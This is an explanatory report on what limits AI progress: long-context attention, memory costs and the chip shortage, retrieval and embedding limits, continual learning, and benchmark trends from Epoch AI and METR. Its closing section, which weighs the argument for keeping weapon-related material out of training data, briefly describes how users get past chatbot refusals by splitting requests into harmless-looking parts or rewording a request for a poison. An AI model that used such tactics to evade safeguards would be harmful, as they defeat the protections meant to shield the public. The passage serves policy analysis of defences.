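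How well a model uses a long context depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on basic versions of tasks with 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply when the tasks became harder. The position of the relevant information also affects performance, even in short contexts. *General Decision Models* (2026) placed the sentence that gave the answer at different points in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among set options, all did worst when the sentence was near the middle.

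These failures need not come from a lack of storage, because a model with a full cache still holds every token. One likely cause is in the attention formula. Suppose one relevant token has an exponent $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}$ that is 10 higher than that of every other token. Among 8,000 other tokens it gets 73 per cent of the weight, but among a million it gets only 2 per cent. Sparse attention could help, because if the index picks out 512 tokens including the relevant one, that token gets 98 per cent. This example is simplified, since real models have many heads and layers.

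Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* is more hopeful. It says that context windows have been growing 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them, though it names cost as a possible obstacle. The longest windows have not kept growing at that rate. Google offered a window of a million tokens in early 2024, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has the same limit in September 2026. The claim that models are getting better at using long contexts is more plausible, since models in 2026 do well on basic tasks at lengths that few models could accept three years earlier. But it is still worth testing a model on the intended task, at the intended length, before relying on a long context.

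### Why memory limits the speed and cost of answers

To write one token, a model's chips must read the parameters the model uses and all or a selected part of the cache. Reading takes longer than calculating. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Producing a token for one user takes about one operation per byte of parameters, so by Singh's calculation more than 99 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

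Companies deal with this by serving many users together, so that all of them share each reading of the parameters. But each user has a different cache, which has to be read separately. Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the time to fetch the cache grows with the number of users, while the time to fetch the parameters does not. With 32 users on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters once each conversation passes about 13,000 tokens.

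The difference in the resources needed can be very large. The figures in the table are for a server with eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory and can read 26.8 terabytes a second. They are calculated as if Llama 3 accepted a million tokens, and the only delay they include is the time spent reading memory.

| | 4,000-token conversations | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cache per user | 1.3 GB | 328 GB |
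| Users that fit | about 380 | 1 |
| Memory read for each step | about 640 GB | 468 GB |
| Most tokens per second, all users | about 16,000 | 57 |

On these assumptions, a token written with a million tokens of context costs about 280 times as much as one written in a short conversation. This is the best evidence for the view that memory is the tighter limit, but the figure applies to an older design. V4.1-Flash needs less long-range cache for a million tokens than Llama 3 needs for 3,000 tokens.

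Companies can also use memory better without changing the model. Older serving systems reserved a large block for each conversation and wasted 60 to 80 per cent of the cache memory. Dividing the cache into small pages cut the waste to below 4 per cent, according to research that Singh cites. When many requests begin with the same instructions or document, the system can store that part of the cache once. DeepSeek also keeps the long-range cache on disks or in ordinary memory for at least 72 hours, so users can return to a conversation without the model reprocessing all of it.

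### The memory-chip shortage

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking 12 to 16 layers of memory and placing the stacks beside the processor. Nvidia's Rubin chip has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, dominate the memory market. Sharma reports that, according to Micron, making one bit of HBM takes the manufacturing capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory. Demand for AI therefore also causes shortages of the memory used in laptops and phones.

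The shortage was still getting worse in late 2026. In October, a basic memory chip for laptops cost $27.50, more than double the price a year earlier and a record for the nineteenth month in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Prices of graphics processors had also soared (Hively, 2026, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese seller of memory products, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and supply to match demand no earlier than late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). He benefits if customers buy early, but the chairman of SK Group, which owns SK Hynix, has predicted a shortage until 2030.

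Estimates of the size of the gap are less reliable. Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60 per cent of demand for HBM by the end of 2027, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. The article also says that manufacturers would need to raise output by roughly 12 per cent to close the gap and will probably manage 7.5 per cent. But if supply meets 60 per cent of demand, it would have to grow by two-thirds to catch up, so the growth figures may cover all memory chips instead of HBM alone.

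The supply of memory chips is limited for now because new factories take years to build, and higher prices cannot produce the chips sooner. Over a longer period, the main limit is cost, since manufacturers can expand if buyers keep paying. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk that they will expand too far. Manufacturers give priority to customers who are less sensitive to price, which favors large AI developers. The shortage is likely to be harder on smaller developers and on people who want to run open-weight models on their own computers. For the largest companies, it makes long contexts more expensive and gives them more reason to shrink the cache.

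## How systems remember from one task to the next

A context window is temporary, however long it is. Answering questions reads the model's parameters without changing them, so they hold nothing new when a conversation ends. If a model worked out yesterday why a client's invoices never match, it has to work that out again today unless the answer was saved outside the parameters.

### The case that this is the main obstacle

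In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) compares such a system to a person with severe amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories. That person could do simple office tasks by following written instructions. But most jobs have exceptions and recurring errors that workers learn as they go, and a supervisor would have to foresee them all and write them down.

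In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks language models' inability to improve with practice is the main reason large companies haven't replaced more workers with AI. He spent over a hundred hours building tools that used the models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, and they never improved with practice as his human editors did. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

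This is one user's experience with models that are now old. But the argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are, because a better model would start each job at a higher level and still not improve at it. In his later essay *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that if developers were close to a system that learns as people do, they wouldn't need to build in so many skills by training on checkable tasks.

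### The case that notes, search and long contexts are enough

Patel's own experience also supports the opposing view. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad at first but good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. So the model did adapt, and the improvement was lost only because the session ended. A system that keeps the transcript, or good notes on it, could start the next session from there. A million-token window holds about 750,000 words, and a company can give the same notes to every copy of the model at once.

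AI systems' ability to learn on the job may also matter less if people do the learning for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is less sceptical than Patel, writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if progress stalled, developers could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

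Who is right depends on how much of a job people can write down. A one-line note can record which folder the weekly reports go in, to adapt an example of Herd's, but no set of notes would teach someone to play the saxophone. Office work involves both kinds of knowledge. Tests in which models complete longer and longer tasks don't settle the question because, as Herd points out, those tasks may need little memory.

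### How external memory works

The first step is to save information, either by storing whole conversations or by having the model pick out facts and save them with a tool. Anthropic offers developers a tool that gives its Claude models a folder of files to search and edit between sessions, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025). Saving selected facts keeps the store tidy, but the model has to predict what will matter later.

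The software then indexes the text, usually by splitting it into passages and using a second model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. Developers train this model so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar lists.

To retrieve passages, the system turns the new question into a list of numbers $q$. It scores each passage by multiplying $q$ number by number with the passage's stored list $x_i$ and adding up the products. It then copies the $k$ passages with the highest scores $q \cdot x_i$ into the context window. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

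When the context fills up, many systems summarise it and continue from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often reversed an improvement he had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. Even if each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 summaries.

Deleting notes matters because outdated ones can mislead the system. If the reports move to a new folder, a search may return both the note with the old location and the note with the new one. Removing a note from a file is much easier than removing a fact from a model's parameters, but the system also has to remove the note's embedding and any summary that repeats the note.

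Storage is cheap, and finding the right passage is a harder problem than storing it. A system that saved 100,000 tokens a day would produce about 146 megabytes of text in a year, or 73,000 passages of 500 tokens each. An index that stored an embedding of 1,024 two-byte numbers for each passage would add about 150 megabytes. Keeping the same text as a key-value cache for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 12 terabytes.

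### What a single embedding can represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a fixed length can't represent every combination of relevant documents. Suppose that for every set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some question should return exactly that set, and that each right document should outscore each wrong one by at least $2\gamma$. All the embeddings are lists of $d$ numbers, scaled so that each is a vector of length 1. The question vectors for two different sets must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ drawn around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one of radius $1+\gamma$. Since volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $d$, the number of sets can't exceed

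$$\binom{n}{k} \leq \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula gives a minimum of 12 numbers per embedding to cover every pair, 52 to cover every set of ten, and 425 to cover every set of 100. The true requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 numbers to cover every pair among 100 documents, where the formula gives 4. Search engines for the whole web typically use fewer than 1,000 numbers per embedding, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

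They then built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two right answers, and the questions cover nearly all possible pairs of 46 people. The leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the right documents among their first 100 results. The best model put fewer than 60 per cent of the right documents in its top two results when it had only the 46 relevant documents to search.

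The length of the embedding doesn't explain these scores, because Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers are enough to represent the 46-document version perfectly. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that when each question has at most $k$ relevant documents, the length needed for nearly the best possible margin grows only as $k \log n$. Going from a million documents to a billion raises that length by about half. They also showed that for large collections the best margin at any length is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which is 0.05 for sets of 100 relevant documents. The figure of 425 above therefore assumes a margin that no embedding could achieve. At a margin of 0.05, Weller and colleagues' formula gives about 335. Their theorem is sound, but embeddings can stay well within its limit when questions have a few relevant documents.

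Models seem to have trouble learning to use that room. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the stored embeddings of 20 datasets fixed and used the right answers to search for the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors found at least 95 per cent of the relevant documents, while those produced by trained models rarely found more than half. The comparison favours the optimised vectors, since no real system knows the answers in advance. Further training didn't close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take some reasoning to match with documents, a large embedding model found 98 per cent of the relevant documents for questions it had trained on, but 25 per cent for new ones.

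### Ways to find more of the right passages

Keyword search is the oldest alternative. BM25, a standard method, counts the words that a question and a document share and gives more weight to rare ones. It scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the smaller test with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a leading embedding model. The two methods fail on different questions, so using both should find more relevant documents.

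Another option is to store several embeddings for each document. In the usual version, every token of the question and of the document has its own vector, and the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\,(q_i \cdot p_j)$$

where $q_1$ to $q_m$ are the question's vectors and the $p_j$ are the document's. Each part of the question finds its best match, and the system averages the results. After training on LIMIT questions, a model of this kind found 99.8 per cent of the right documents for new questions in the tests of Wikum and colleagues, while the large single-vector model found 6.8 per cent.

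In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which training closed much of the gap on LIMIT, so the LIMIT result may depend on the training method. They therefore built a harder test, using a shop with 50,000 products. Its requests combine several requirements, each with alternatives, such as "red or blue, and waterproof or lined". Multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector ones even after training. The researchers also prove that for some collections of this form, single vectors must be exponentially long while sets of vectors can stay fairly small. However, multi-vector models need a much larger index.

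Splitting documents into sections is a step in the same direction that takes fewer resources. *SkillRep* (2026) studied how systems find stored instructions for tasks, and added sections to those instructions that the requests didn't need. The extra sections made the right document harder to find by its single embedding, but not by a search of its sections. A long file of miscellaneous notes is therefore a poor memory for a system that gives each file one embedding.

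The most accurate method is to have a language model read the candidate passages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them at once with all 46 documents. But a model can't read a large document store for every question, and it can't choose a passage that the first search missed.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

Search retrieves text, but it doesn't make a model better at a skill that nobody has described. To improve such a skill, developers would need continual learning, which means updating the model's parameters from experience after deployment. The main difficulty is that new training damages old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

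It happens because the same parameters serve many purposes. After long training, the loss on the old material is close to a minimum, so almost any change makes it worse. If an update changes the parameters $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$, the old loss becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the old loss rises in each direction. Training on new text alone takes no account of $H$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as overwriting that only retraining can repair. Forgetting should be worse the less the new task resembles the old one, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds.

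The common remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training so that the update also keeps the loss on that material low. Replay works, but the amount to replay keeps growing. A model updated daily on all the text it had received since the start would process 183 times as much text in a year as it received. Developers can replay a sample instead, but the model may forget what the sample leaves out. Keeping old examples also creates privacy risks in regulated industries, as *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

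A second approach changes fewer parameters. LoRA, a popular method, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. But the added parameters still affect every answer, so LoRA doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a model trained with LoRA on one set of medical images and then on another lost over half its performance on the first set. A version that sent different inputs to different groups of added parameters lost 5 per cent.

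Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, took the idea of separate parts further. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer of a million slots, of which each token uses only 128. For each new fact, they updated only the top 500 slots that the fact used heavily but ordinary text rarely used. They taught the model 1,000 facts, one at a time, and the table shows how far its score fell on Natural Questions, which tests other facts.

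| What the training changed | Fall in score on other facts |
|---|---|
| All parameters | 89% |
| Added LoRA parameters | 71% |
| 500 memory slots at a time | 11% |

The model with memory slots learned the new facts at least as well as the others. An 11 per cent loss is still a lot for 1,000 facts. If each further thousand caused the same proportional loss, less than a third of the original score would remain after 10,000. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and also reports little forgetting, so developers may not have to train a new model from scratch.

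Other designs learn while they read. The previous section described linear attention, which adds each new key and value to a fixed grid of numbers $S$. A test-time update instead corrects the grid's error:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \eta\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value that the grid already gives for the key $k_t$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. If that value is right, the grid doesn't change. Each update is one step of ordinary training, carried out on a small part of the model as it reads. Titans, a design cited in the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), belongs to this family. Nested designs update some parts at every token and others much less often, so that the slower parts can hold lasting knowledge. These memories last beyond the session only if the system saves them.

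### The 2026 results on updating whole models

The most encouraging recent results come from updating models with large amounts of varied text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after the models' original training data ended. Five of the six got better at questions about later news, and five improved on earlier news. Every model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its original score. Training on 6 billion carefully chosen tokens worked about as well as training on a broader set of 40 billion.

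Many individual answers changed in ways these averages don't show. The next table gives the share of true-or-false questions that four of the models newly got right and the share they newly got wrong.

| Model | Earlier news: gained | Earlier news: lost | Later news: gained | Later news: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
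| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

Some of these changes must be guesses that came out differently, since a guess at such a question is right half the time. The losses were generally smaller on multiple-choice questions. Still, a company that relied on a particular answer couldn't assume it would get the same one after an update.

Only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in the new text had never appeared in an earlier crawl, so the models were in effect retraining on old material as they learned. That is realistic for keeping a model up to date with the web, but it provides little evidence about learning from one employer's corrections, which are few and narrow in scope. Lin and colleagues tested something closer to that and found that ordinary training did severe damage.

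Overtraining may also make models harder to update. With one exception, models originally trained on more tokens per parameter gained less from the new text. Six models are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, overtraining a model to make it cheap to run would also make it slower to learn later.

### What products use

Memory in the main chatbots works through text. According to the Social Science Research Council, ChatGPT in October 2025 began each conversation with saved facts about the user and the user's messages from roughly the last 20 to 40 conversations. Claude could search past conversations when needed, and Anthropic was introducing an automatic summary of each user's preferences. In a comment on Herd's essay, the writer known as Gwern observed that ChatGPT recalled things from earlier sessions either completely or not at all. Retrieval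 produces this pattern, whereas retrained parameters would probably produce vaguer recall.

Giving each user a separate set of parameters would also be expensive, because the hardware could no longer read the parameters once to serve many users. Another commenter on the essay, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, adds that even small personal additions to the parameters would tie each user to particular machines. Developers instead update everyone's model at once by releasing a new version. Changing a model's parameters to learn from an individual user's work is still mostly a research project.

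Testing is another obstacle. Before a company relies on a model, it collects test results, security reviews and sometimes an outside approval, which all apply only to one exact set of parameters. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing the use of these records is a bigger drawback of continual learning than the computing time, and proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the published parameter file. But if the model's answers change, the old test results may no longer describe it, even though the file is the same.

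## Whether capability growth has slowed

In late 2026, the best models were still improving on broad sets of tests about as fast as two years earlier, but they had gained much less on work that has to be right nearly every time. If data or memory were already limiting AI systems, test results should show it. A shortage of text would make each doubling of computation improve models less than the last one did, and scores on knowledge tests would stop rising. Too little memory would make models fail more often as tasks got longer.

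This progress is evidence against the claim that human text ran out in 2024, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, whose median date for full use of that text is 2028.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, or standard test, can't track progress for long, because models soon answer nearly all of its questions correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them, and a good result on a hard benchmark is stronger evidence of a model's general ability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

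According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, although the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. A newer Epoch AI analysis, which includes models from August 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The best score went from 136.6 for o1-mini that month to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is close to 15 points a year in both periods, so there is no sign of slowing.

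Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This is the index's best evidence for the plateau view, since it suggests that progress would have been less than half as fast without the new methods. But by then developers were putting much of their effort into reasoning models, so the comparison probably understates what pretraining alone could have achieved.

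Scores on knowledge tests haven't stalled either. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and beat Claude Opus 4.8 by over seven points. The article also suggests that Fable 5 may be larger than any earlier public model from Anthropic, which would fit Li's finding that larger models recall more obscure facts.

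### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to each model. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50 per cent time horizon), and $s$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

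Models fail more often on longer tasks, as the memory view predicts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that they had more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. But whatever makes long tasks hard, developers have kept extending the horizon. On the revised set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, it doubled every 131 days from 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole series.

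METR's newest measurements are the least certain, because estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress, so a slowdown or an acceleration could easily go unnoticed.

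In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it works best where a program can check the answer.

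Two statistical checks of the earlier data give more support to the trend than to the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which the available data couldn't rule out.

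Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from using human time as the unit.

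The Epoch index has a similar problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so whether progress appears exponential or stalled depends on the scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, describes a rule of thumb that 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent reliability. A steady gain of 14 points a year is therefore linear on the index but exponential in task length, which grows sevenfold each year.

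### Reliability and real research work

Few employers would accept a worker who finished half of the assigned tasks. METR also reads the fitted curve at 80 per cent success, and the horizons are then much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
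| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 95 per cent success gives a time horizon of only about five minutes. But Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another model from early 2026, at 4 hours, so reliability on METR's tasks has improved too.

If a model made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour, its 50 per cent horizon would be $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$, or about 3.1, times its 80 per cent horizon. The measured ratios between the two horizons are larger, so success falls more slowly with task length than it would at a constant error rate. This is weak evidence that accumulated errors, including those from lost context, are not the only cause of failure. The evidence is weak because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which also flattens the curve.

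In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin doubts that even the 80 per cent figures apply to real jobs. Every task in the original set can be scored by a program, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require care with limited resources.

OpenAI has published success rates on its own research tasks, which avoid some of these problems. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The other two come from fitting a METR-style curve to those rates, using each range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

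| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80 per cent horizon barely changed. Each curve is based on only two figures, and the 80 per cent estimates lie well outside the range of the data. But Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

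Naam calculates that those forecasts overstate the length of real tasks by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Up to a factor of ten may come from METR timing generally skilled programmers, who take longer than specialists in the field. The rest is a real difference between benchmarks and work. It is harder to say how much of that difference reflects slow progress, because researchers may hand over harder jobs as models improve. Success rates also vary widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

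### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether data limits a leading developer comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal records. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. A large new source of data might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

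METR saw no major obstacle in data, computation or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language article on the findings, METR had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

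Part of the speed-up came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. On the Epoch index, its best public model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic had taken a narrow lead. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that progress has accelerated, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he concedes that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump with no change in the underlying rate. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

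### Why some forecasters expect slowing

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Much of the recent gain came from expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, which developers can only do once. Suppose a developer's computing budget grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning takes 2 per cent of it. If that share rises to 10 per cent the next year and 50 per cent the year after, the computation used for reinforcement learning grows 25-fold each year. After that, the share can at most double, so reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the whole budget. Longer reasoning is an expensive substitute because the developer pays for it again with every answer.

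Limited money and chips could also slow progress. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and is on course to pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. If these trends continue, developers will have to ration long reasoning or charge more for it.

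Rising test costs are less convincing evidence of a slowdown. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200, more than for any other model the testing firm Artificial Analysis had tried, but only about 10 per cent more than for the most expensive earlier Opus model. Costs can also fall as scores rise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, though these are the company's figures for its own product.

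By contrast, other forecasters shortened their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz cites the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano as examples. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. If AI is already speeding up research, better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computation. This is a real answer to Ord's argument, but it depends heavily on the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

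### How to tell the causes apart

Continued progress doesn't show that data is no limit, because developers increased several things at once. As a simple model, let yearly progress be

$$\Delta K = a\,\Delta\ln C + b\,\Delta\ln D + c\,\Delta\ln R + d\,\Delta\ln T$$

where $K$ is capability, $C$ computation for pretraining, $D$ distinct human text, $R$ computation for reinforcement learning, and $T$ the tokens of reasoning per answer. If all four doubled every year, the record would reveal only the sum $a+b+c+d$. If the supply of text stopped growing, faster growth in $R$ or $T$ could hide the loss entirely.

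Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need about one-sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same capability. It attributes this reduction to better software, but better training text would have the same effect.

Some models in the Epoch index allow a comparison closer to a controlled one. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, R1 scored 139.7 a month later, and an improved R1 scored 142.0 in May 2025. The total gain of nearly 9 points equals more than seven months of progress at the leading edge, and it required no new round of pretraining. The index can therefore rise quickly even if developers have run out of new text to pretrain on.

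A developer could measure the effect of the amount of human text by training four models of the same size with the same computation. Two would train on all the available text, and two on a tenth of it repeated ten times. One model from each pair would then get the same reinforcement learning, and all four would be tested with the same limit on reasoning. If the extra text improved results only for the models without reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning could replace the missing text. If it improved results for both, text would still be a limit. Running the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the difference grows with scale.

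Measuring the effect of memory requires a different test, in which the same model attempts a series of related tasks with and without access to its earlier attempts. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve with experience at a complex board game. Its first results suggest that they struggle to improve, according to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A slowdown would also take time to confirm. Recent scores on the Epoch index are uncertain by about 3 points either way. If growth fell from 14 points a year to 7, the best score would be less than 2 points below the old trend after three months, which is too small a gap to detect. After a year, the gap would be 7 points. This would be evidence of a data shortage only if computing budgets had kept growing as before and developers had not paused training for safety.

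## The argument that developers will withhold dangerous training data

Some researchers expect developers to leave material that could help someone make a weapon out of their training data. The argument has five steps:

1. A model's capabilities come from its training data.
2. Nobody can trick or persuade a model into revealing something it never learned.
3. A developer can't recall a model's parameters after publishing them.
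4. Dangerous material is a small share of the data, so leaving it out costs little.
5. Developers that face lawsuits or regulation will therefore leave it out.

### How well the premises hold

The link between data and capability is closest in biology. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that nobody knows all the rules by which a virus infects a cell, so a biological model can't learn by practising, as a chess program does, and has to learn patterns from measurements. Hacking is more like chess, because a program can check whether an attack on a test system worked. A model might therefore learn to hack through reinforcement learning even if its developer had removed every document about hacking from its training data.

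Post-training teaches most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in their parameters. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, or by asking for a molecule with certain properties instead of a poison. Those tricks don't work if the knowledge is missing. But a user who already has a missing document can put it in the context window, and a capable model may work out some of the other missing knowledge from general science.

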